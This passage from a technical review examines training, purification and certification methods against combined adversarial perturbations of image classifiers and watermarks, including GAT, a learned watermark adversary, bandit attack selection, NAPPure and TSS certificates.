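The two methods also appear to have used different loss functions. GAT used the Mądry loss, while the supplement cites the paper that introduced TRADES for the augmented models, which suggests they used that loss. With TRADES, GAT reached only 34.0% under the semantic types and 5.0% under all six on the same network, compared with 47.5% and 9.8% for plain augmentation. If both methods did use TRADES in those runs, random changes beat optimized ones. The two-thirds figure is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what augmentation can do. Repeating the experiment with fresh random changes and the Mądry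 loss would settle the question.

### Missing baselines and tests

The other adversarially trained models in the comparison were trained with noise or, in two cases, a perceptual distance. Their low scores show that noise training doesn't protect a model against composite attacks. But because none of them was trained on the semantic types one at a time, the comparison doesn't establish that a model has to train on mixtures to resist these attacks.

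A suitable baseline would use Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy with GAT's six types, training on whichever single attack produces the highest loss for each image. With seven steps per attack, this takes 42 gradient calculations, the same as GAT, so any remaining difference would come from combining the types. The augmentation experiment can't replace this baseline because its random changes are also mixtures.

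The tests also use the same components and intervals as the training. Hsiung and colleagues do not report GAT's accuracy against a 15-degree rotation, L2 noise or a flow perturbation. An easier check would be to replace the contrast component, which multiplies every pixel, with the version that stretches values away from the mean grey level. A model that has learned to handle contrast changes in general should be robust to both.

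Laidlaw and Feizi's model, trained on composites of three perturbation types, looked much less robust when the test search had three times as many steps as the training search. This raises a further doubt about the results of Hsiung and colleagues, who increased the steps per component only from seven in training to ten in testing, although their test could also repeat the whole chain up to five times.

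Some evidence suggests that GAT's robustness extends beyond short searches. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss across the full range of each semantic perturbation, and GAT's curves were lower, flatter and smoother than those of the other models. The plots don't depend on gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain this result. But they cover only images the researchers selected, change one parameter at a time, and leave out noise. An attack designed around GAT, with fine grids for the semantic parameters and AutoAttack for the noise, would be a much harder test.

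### A learned adversary for watermarks

*Compositional Adversarial Training for Robust Visual Watermarking* (Satheesh, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2026) applies composite training to invisible watermarks. One network, the embedder, hides a message in an image, and another, the extractor, reads it back. People crop, recompress and recolour images before passing them on, so the message has to survive chains of edits. Developers usually train for this by applying random edits. Satheesh and colleagues instead train a third network to choose edits that make the extractor fail.

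This adversary looks at the current image, remembers what it has already applied, and gives each of $K$ kinds of edit a probability. The next image is

$$x_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\pi_t^{(i)}\,f_i\big(x_t;\lambda_t^{(i)}\big),$$

where $f_i$ is an edit, $\lambda_t^{(i)}$ is its strength and $\pi_t^{(i)}$ is its weight. The formula has the same form as the surrogate image in scheduled CAA. The difference is that when the method computes the image, it sets one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, so the extractor always receives a properly edited image and never a blend. Only the gradient calculation treats the weights as continuous. (This trick is called a straight-through Gumbel-Softmax.)

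The adversary learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{msg}}\big]+\lambda_{\text{ent}}H(\pi),$$

where $L_{\text{msg}}$ measures errors in the recovered message and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the adversary's choices, which is highest when it uses all the edits equally often. The entropy term keeps the adversary from settling on one destructive sequence. The paper says in places that the method also optimizes the strength of each edit, but its equations draw the strengths at random from a fixed range. The adversary therefore learns which edits to use and in what order, but not how strong to make them.

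A single backward pass trains the watermark networks and the adversary together, reversing the gradient's sign for the adversary. This adds only 20–30% to the computation needed for training. GAT needs much more computation because it searches for harmful perturbation strengths again for every batch, whereas the watermark adversary reuses what it has learned from earlier images.

Satheesh and colleagues overstate the difference between their method and GAT when they describe GAT's scheduling as a discrete search, since scheduled CAA also follows gradients through a matrix of continuous weights. They also say that their adversary can discover combinations "not enumerable by hand", but they limit chains to two edits because longer ones either ruined the images or required much weaker edits. The 11 kinds of edit in their image tests form only 121 ordered pairs, and they test those pairs themselves.

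### Results for watermarks

The main measure is capacity, an estimate of how many bits of the message get through reliably. If the extractor reads each bit correctly with probability $p$, the capacity per bit is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Capacity is 0.53 at 90% accuracy, 0.71 at 95% and 0.92 at 99%, so a small improvement in accuracy can increase capacity substantially. The table shows the average capacity, in bits, on images from the same collection as the training data. The "random" models had the same amount of augmentation but no learned adversary.

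| Model and message length | One edit, random | One edit, adversary | Two edits, random | Two edits, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSeal 0.0, 96 bits | 81.1 | 82.9 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0, 256 bits | 106.4 | 125.6 | 96.1 | 108.3 |
| PixelSeal, 128 bits | 56.2 | 91.9 | 98.8 | 107.7 |

The adversary improved capacity in all six comparisons, by 2% to 64%, and the gains were similar on a separate set of photographs. The one-edit and two-edit columns are not comparable with each other because they come from separate training setups and the edits in the pairs are weaker. For these reasons, PixelSeal can do better after two edits than after one.

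The largest gain, PixelSeal's 64%, comes mainly from better reading of unedited images rather than from robustness. The randomly trained models evidently had not finished learning to read a clean watermark. On unedited images, the randomly trained PixelSeal read only 91.8% of bits correctly, compared with 98.6% for the version trained with the adversary, and capacity rose by 54%. For VideoSeal 1.0, capacity rose by 30% on unedited images but only 18% overall.

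VideoSeal 0.0 had learned to read a clean watermark, with 99.7% of bits correct on unedited images, and the adversary added just 2% against single edits. Faster learning is a real benefit of the method, as Satheesh and colleagues say, but VideoSeal 0.0 better shows what the adversary adds once both models can read a clean watermark. The gain of about 11% against two edits is the best evidence here that adversarial combinations help.

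Capacity can also rise without average accuracy improving. For VideoSeal 1.0 under two edits, the share of bits read correctly went from 82.9% to 82.7%, while capacity rose by 13%. Training against the adversary made the model better at some pairs, such as two compression edits, and worse at others, such as two changes in pixel values. Capacity rises faster at high accuracies, so average capacity can increase when accuracy becomes more uneven across pairs, even if average accuracy stays the same.

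The same pattern appeared in video, with a worse outcome. On videos from a different source than the training data, VideoSeal 1.0's capacity under repeated compression rose from 33.3 to 69.4 bits, but it lost enough on easier pairs of edits that its overall capacity under two edits fell from 104.3 to 99.1 bits.

Satheesh and colleagues also changed parts of the method, using PixelSeal. One version replaces the learned choice of edits with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, balancing those that have worked well against those it has rarely tried. The figures are capacities in bits.

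| Training | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 56.2 | 98.8 |
| Full method | 91.9 | 107.7 |
| Without the entropy term | 54.7 | 0.7 |
| Simpler image features for the adversary | 68.7 | 105.4 |
| Bandit in place of the learned choice | 87.9 | 75.9 |

Without the entropy term, the two-edit model read bits no better than chance. The bandit version was also worse than random edits in the two-edit setting. A targeted adversary can therefore do more harm than good if it concentrates on too few sequences. This may be relevant to GAT, where random order takes much less compute than learned order and scores only about three points lower.

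The tests measure average performance over a fixed list of edits, with no attacker searching for the worst pair. They therefore show better resistance to ordinary editing, which is the method's purpose, but don't establish resistance to someone deliberately trying to erase the mark. Satheesh and colleagues leave longer chains of edits and higher-level semantic changes to future work.

### Choosing among many separate attacks

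Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, use a bandit algorithm for a different purpose, to choose the single perturbation type used in each training step. (The paper is also titled *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*.) They fine-tune a classifier against 21 separate types, including fog, snow, blur, JPEG compression, colour shifts and three kinds of Lp noise.

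The reward $R_v$ for type $v$ has two parts. One measures how quickly the loss under that type has been falling. The other estimates whether training on it has helped or harmed the model's resistance to the other types. The algorithm then gives each type the score

$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times it has used type $v$ and $\alpha$ controls how strongly it favours high rewards. The second term is larger for rarely used types. The algorithm picks types at random in proportion to their scores, multiplied by a weight for how important each type is.

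The method needs the second part of the reward because the perturbation types interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues took a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuned it on 11 types one after another, and measured its accuracy against all 11 before and after each round. A round lowered accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points across the 121 results. Training on semantic types often reduced resistance to Lp noise, which fits with GAT's losses under AutoAttack.

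Wang and colleagues explain the interference with a local approximation. Suppose training on a new type moves the weights by a distance $d$. Let $g$ be the size of the gradient of the average loss over the old and new types, $\psi$ the angle between that gradient and the new type's gradient, and $h$ the largest curvature of the average loss. The average loss then changes by at most about

$$-g\,d\cos\psi+\tfrac12 h\,d^2,$$

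which is negative as long as $d<2g\cos\psi/h$ and $\psi$ is below 90 degrees. Small updates that alternate between types are therefore safer than a long run on one type. The argument is reasonable, but it only holds close to the starting weights, and Wang and colleagues do not report measuring $g$, $\psi$ or $h$ in their networks.

The table compares the bandit with simpler strategies. Average robust accuracy is a weighted mean over the 21 attacks, each applied separately. All figures are percentages.

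| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, average robust | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, average robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.9 | 33.5 | 80.4 | 40.2 |
| Random choice of type | 84.6 | 51.4 | 93.3 | 55.9 |
| Average loss over all types | 84.6 | 51.5 | 93.0 | 56.3 |
| Bandit | 85.3 | 51.8 | 93.9 | 57.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on many perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, the bandit beats random choice by 0.4 points, which is about the same as the variation between runs. On SVHN, it beats random choice by 1.9 points, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance given five runs of each method. The bandit and random choice each take about 40 minutes, while averaging the loss over all 21 types takes 13 hours.

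Adding more semantic types to the training steadily raised overall average accuracy but slightly lowered accuracy under Lp noise. GAT shows a similar tradeoff with six types. On CIFAR-10, the bandit-trained model gained accuracy on unaltered images, while GAT lost some. This may be because the bandit method's loss also includes the original image.

An average over separate attacks is an easier test than their union, and full composition is harder still. Wang and colleagues did not test composite perturbations but list them as future work, noting that combining types strategically may produce stronger attacks. Their method could supply the baseline that GAT lacks. One could fine-tune a noise-trained model on GAT's six components, one per training step, and then attack it with scheduled CAA to measure how much of GAT's robustness requires training on composite examples.

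## Purification and certified guarantees against combined perturbations

Purification tries to restore an attacked image to something close to the original before it reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier as adversarial training does. Recent purifiers mostly rely on a diffusion model that has learned what natural images look like. *NAPPure* compares its method with two of them, DiffPure and LM. DiffPure adds random noise to the attacked image and then runs the diffusion model's denoising process, which ideally removes the adversarial noise along with the random noise. LM adjusts the pixels step by step to make the image more probable under the model.

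Both work best when the clean image is close to the attacked one, as it is with faint noise. Blur, patches and distortion can move the attacked image much further from the clean one. In the earlier strip of grey pixels, a half-pixel flow changed 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 to 0.20, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, so undoing it means changing one pixel by 0.30. A purifier limited to small changes leaves the distortion in place, but one that can change any pixel by 0.30 can also produce many wrong images, and for a traffic sign, one of them might show a different speed limit.

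### Searching for the image and the changes together

*NAPPure* assumes that the defender knows which perturbation types the attacker may use, but not their settings. It searches for a clean image $x$ and perturbation parameters $\varepsilon$ that together explain the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$, by minimizing

$$\lVert D(x+\sigma n)-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\,\phi(\varepsilon)+\lambda_2\,\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-f(x,\varepsilon)\rVert_2^2.$$

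The first term adds random noise $\sigma n$ to $x$ and measures the diffusion model $D$'s error in recovering $x$, which is small if $x$ looks natural. The second term penalizes large perturbations. The third applies the known transformation $f$ to the candidate image and compares the result with the attacked image. The search starts from the attacked image with no perturbation, then alternates between updating $x$ and updating $\varepsilon$, usually for 500 rounds.

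On the strip, the original image and half a pixel of flow reproduce the attacked image exactly. A wrong candidate such as 0.50, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 would also need a whole pixel of flow at the first position, which the second term penalizes. Additive noise allows no such check, because for any candidate, some noise pattern will turn it into the attacked image. If every noise pattern is equally acceptable, only the first term matters, and the method reduces to LM.

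For a composite attack, $f$ can be a chain of several transformations. Searching for all their parameters directly works, but the perturbations interfere with each other and make the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ hard to tune. The NAPPure-joint variant therefore replaces each transformation with a blend,

$$\hat f(x,\varepsilon)=w\,f(x,\varepsilon)+(1-w)\,x,$$

and learns the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, along with the other parameters. Setting $w$ to 0 switches that perturbation off.

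### Four perturbation types in one attack

The composite test applied blur, a patch, flow and noise in a single attack on 512 images from GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent and includes single-type results for comparison. In the single-type tests, plain NAPPure was given the perturbation type, whereas NAPPure-joint accounted for all four.

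| Defence | Flow alone | Average of four separate attacks | All four in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| LM | 8.8 | 38.7 | 15.8 |
| DiffPure | 21.9 | 47.6 | 30.0 |
| NAPPure | 51.4 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| NAPPure-joint | 37.4 | 59.3 | 54.5 |

NAPPure-joint beat plain NAPPure by 17 points against the composite attack, far more than chance would explain with 512 images. It beat DiffPure by 24 points. The single-type tests included an adversarially trained model, but the composite test did not.

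The separate attacks used a 5 × 5 blur, a 7 × 7 patch, flow of up to 1.2 pixels and noise of up to 24/255. The composite attack used smaller versions of all four, but *NAPPure* does not report their sizes. They must have been much smaller, because the undefended classifier kept 12.7% accuracy against all four together and only 1.6% against full-strength flow alone. NAPPure-joint also did better against the mixture than against flow alone. The 54.5% result is therefore weak evidence of robustness to all four perturbations at full strength.

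It is also unclear how much the attacker knew about the defence. The paper describes its attacks as white-box for each defence, but the objective it gives maximizes the classifier's loss on the attacked image without including the purifier. An attacker who knew about the purifier would look for images that still fool the classifier after purification. The attack may have ignored the purifier, since LM and the undefended classifier have the same accuracy under the patch attack, 13.67%, or 70 of the 512 images. This could be a coincidence, but we would expect it if both received the same attacked images and LM barely changed them.

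The method also depends on the defender's list of perturbation types. None of the four is a colour change, so a hue shift would need its own transformation in the chain.

### What a certificate proves

New attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in tests, which Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) give in *TSS* as a reason to look for proofs. A certificate proves that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Accuracy against the best possible attacker is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an actual attack.

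A proof has to cover the whole range of settings, because even on a fine grid, a harmful angle could lie between two harmless ones. The usual method is to divide the range into small cells and prove the guarantee for each one. As in a grid search, the number of cells multiplies with each added parameter, so five parameters with 20 cells each need 3.2 million proofs.

Rotation adds a second difficulty because it resamples the image. Rotating twice by 15 degrees does not give quite the same image as rotating once by 30. Similarly, a half-pixel shift turns the row 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, while a single whole-pixel shift of the original row gives 0, 0, 1, 0. A proof has to account for this extra blurring.

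### Transformation-specific smoothing

Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), applies many random transformations to an image, runs the classifier on each result and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this smoothed classifier rather than the original.

Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose smoothing adds random brightness shifts with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If an attacker has already shifted the brightness by $b$, the total shifts have mean $b$ instead. The two distributions overlap, which limits how many answers can change. If the correct label wins a share $p$ of the answers on the original image, it still wins on the attacked one whenever

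$$|b|<\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues use $\tau=0.4$ and certify shifts of up to 0.4, so the label needs more than 84% of the answers.

This argument works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Li and colleagues call a transformation "resolvable" if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter. Gaussian blur, contrast and translation are also resolvable (translation only if the borders are reflected rather than black), as is the chain of all four. The certificate can therefore apply to the chain as a single transformation with several parameters.

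The perturbations still add up. If the attacker multiplies each pixel by $e^k$ and then adds $b$, the condition becomes

$$\sqrt{(k/\sigma)^2+(b/\tau)^2}<\Phi^{-1}(\tilde p),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random contrast parameter. The share $\tilde p$ is lower than $p$ because the contrast change also rescales the random brightness shifts. With both standard deviations at 0.4, certifying a contrast factor of 0.6 together with a shift of 0.4 requires the label to win about 99.9% of the original answers, compared with 84% for the shift alone.

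Rotation is not resolvable, so TSS certifies it by sampling angles. It rotates the image by many closely spaced angles, 556 of them on CIFAR-10, and smooths the prediction for each rotated copy with random pixel noise. This gives each copy an L2 ball of radius $R$ in which the prediction cannot change. TSS then calculates an upper bound $M$ on the L2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest copy. If $M<R$, the balls cover the whole range. With an extra L2 perturbation of size $\delta$, the condition becomes $M+\delta<R$.

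### Certified accuracy for single and composed changes

The table shows certified accuracy and, after the slash, the same model's accuracy under an attack adapted to that model. All figures are percentages of 500 test images.

| Perturbations | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 / 87.4 | 70.0 / 70.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, both ±40% | 82.4 / 85.8 | 61.4 / 68.4 |
| Blur, translation, brightness and contrast | 58.2 / 67.8 | 32.8 / 47.4 |
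| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 / 69.4 | 30.4 / 37.8 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4 / 68.2 | 26.8 / 36.8 |
| The same with L2 noise of 0.05 | 55.2 / 64.0 | 26.6 / 36.4 |

The four-type chain has the lowest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the resolvable transformations, even though its perturbation budgets are small. On ImageNet, it allows translations of up to 10 pixels and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. Translation alone has a certified accuracy of 50.0% at up to 100 pixels. The difference between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.4 points for brightness and 14.6 points for the chain. The model's true accuracy against the chain lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

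Adding L2 noise to rotation and brightness barely lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the guarantee covers L2 noise only up to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity noise of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of up to 1.74, about 35 times that limit. For images of that size, an L2 guarantee of 0.05 covers L-infinity noise of only about 0.23/255, less than a quarter of one brightness level.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet model for rotation classifies 46.2% of them correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Against rotation alone, the ordinary network is about as accurate as the smoothed one (37.0% and 37.8%). Smoothing helps in practice against the three-part mixture, which reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to 14.0%.

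These certificates are also statistical. They are based on a sample of the classifier's predictions, so each has a small chance of being wrong, which Li and colleagues set at 0.1%.

### Bounding the output over a range

Other methods certify the network without smoothing it, and their certificates have no chance of error. They calculate bounds on how much each pixel's value can change over a range of perturbation parameters, then propagate those bounds through the network to check whether another label could score highest.

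Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, represent the perturbation as extra layers at the start of the network. The red, green and blue levels are piecewise linear functions of the hue angle, so a few ReLU units can reproduce them exactly. A verifier built for Lp noise can then bound the output over a range of hues. The paper gives similar layers for saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation.

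Bounding a transformation one operation at a time can lose a lot of precision. For example, a pixel interpolated between two neighbours that are both 0.2 has the value $0.2t+0.2(1-t)$, which is always 0.2. If a method bounds the two terms separately, each can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so their sum appears to range from 0 to 0.4. Each further transformation in a chain can loosen the bounds more.

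DeepG avoids the problem by bounding the whole chain at once. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues sample parameter values, fit a straight line under the resulting pixel values, and lower it by the most the true curve could dip below it between samples. In their example of a pixel under a rotation of $\varphi$ radians, the first line is $1.07-0.90\varphi$. The possible violation is 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, so they lower the line by 0.10 to $0.97-0.90\varphi$. An upper line works the same way. A NeurIPS (2019) review summary described the paper as apparently the first to verify non-trivial combinations of geometric transformations.

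Balunović and colleagues report certified images as a share of those each network classifies correctly. Multiplying this share by the network's initial accuracy makes it comparable with the figures for TSS.

| CIFAR-10 perturbations | Share of correct images certified | Share of all images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 87.8% | 62.5% |
| Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | 54.2% | 37.1% |
| Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 54.4% | 39.8% |

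Each row uses a different network, so the drop isn't purely an effect of composition. Still, the method certified far fewer images in the last row than in the first, even though the rotation was a tenth as large. Attacks succeeded on only 3.8% of the correctly classified images in the last row, and about 42% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. A baseline that bounds each step separately certified no images in either composed row.

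Li and colleagues compared methods for certifying CIFAR-10 images against rotations of up to 30 degrees. TSS certified 63.6% of images, the layer method of Mohapatra and colleagues at most 49.4%, and DeepG 10.6%. The methods certify different models and give different kinds of guarantee, but TSS clearly performs better on large ranges. It was also the only one of the three to certify images from the standard ImageNet dataset.

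### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made range-bounding much faster by redesigning DeepG to run on graphics processors. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, their version certified the same 65% of images as the original but took 1.9 seconds per image instead of about 40 minutes. They note that the same mathematics applies to compositions, but they tested only single transformations.

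The speed-up would not be enough for many parameters at once. The rotation test divided its range into 20 cells, so each cell took about a tenth of a second. Dividing each of five parameters into 20 would give 3.2 million cells, which at that rate would take about three and a half days per image. Cells with several parameters would probably take longer and have looser bounds.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) verifies systems that act on images when several geometric transformations affect different objects in view. It does not cover non-geometric changes such as hue shifts.

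Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, certify classifiers against camera movement, which changes the perspective of a flat scene. They vary only one direction of movement at a time, and the certified rates are already low. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25% of MNIST images, 7% of CIFAR-10 images and no GTSRB images. On MNIST, the share fell from 76% for turns of up to 1 degree to zero at 10 degrees. The GTSRB result may somewhat understate the networks' robustness, because 178 of the 600 runs across all six directions timed out.

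*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothing to give a single certificate for noise in an image combined with changed words in the accompanying text. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) shapes the random noise to match the differences between an image and similar ones in the training data. Its certificate covers an ellipsoid of likely variations but doesn't guarantee robustness to any particular range of angles or hues.

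No published certificate seems to cover hue, rotation and Lp noise together. The closest is still the TSS result for rotation, brightness and L2 noise. Generalized adversarial training improves accuracy under attacks that include all three types, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to untested attacks.

Hue shifts should be easy to certify on their own. Two successive shifts equal one larger shift, so a classifier that averages its answers over the whole colour wheel would give the same result for any shift, though it could no longer use hue to identify objects. Combining hue shifts with rotation is harder because rotation blends neighbouring pixels, and the result depends on whether the blending happens before or after the shift. Blending pure red and pure green equally gives a dark yellow, which a 60-degree hue shift turns into dark green, (0, 0.5, 0). Shifting the two colours first and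 then blending them gives a pale green, (0.5, 1, 0.5). A certificate would have to bound this difference at every coloured edge in the image.

Scheduled CAA would be even harder to certify. It clips pixel values after changing brightness, whereas the TSS certificates assume no clipping. With clipping, raising a pixel of 0.9 by 0.2 and then lowering it by 0.2 gives 0.8, so the two shifts do not cancel. The attacker can also choose the order of the six perturbation types, so a proof would have to hold for all 720 orders.
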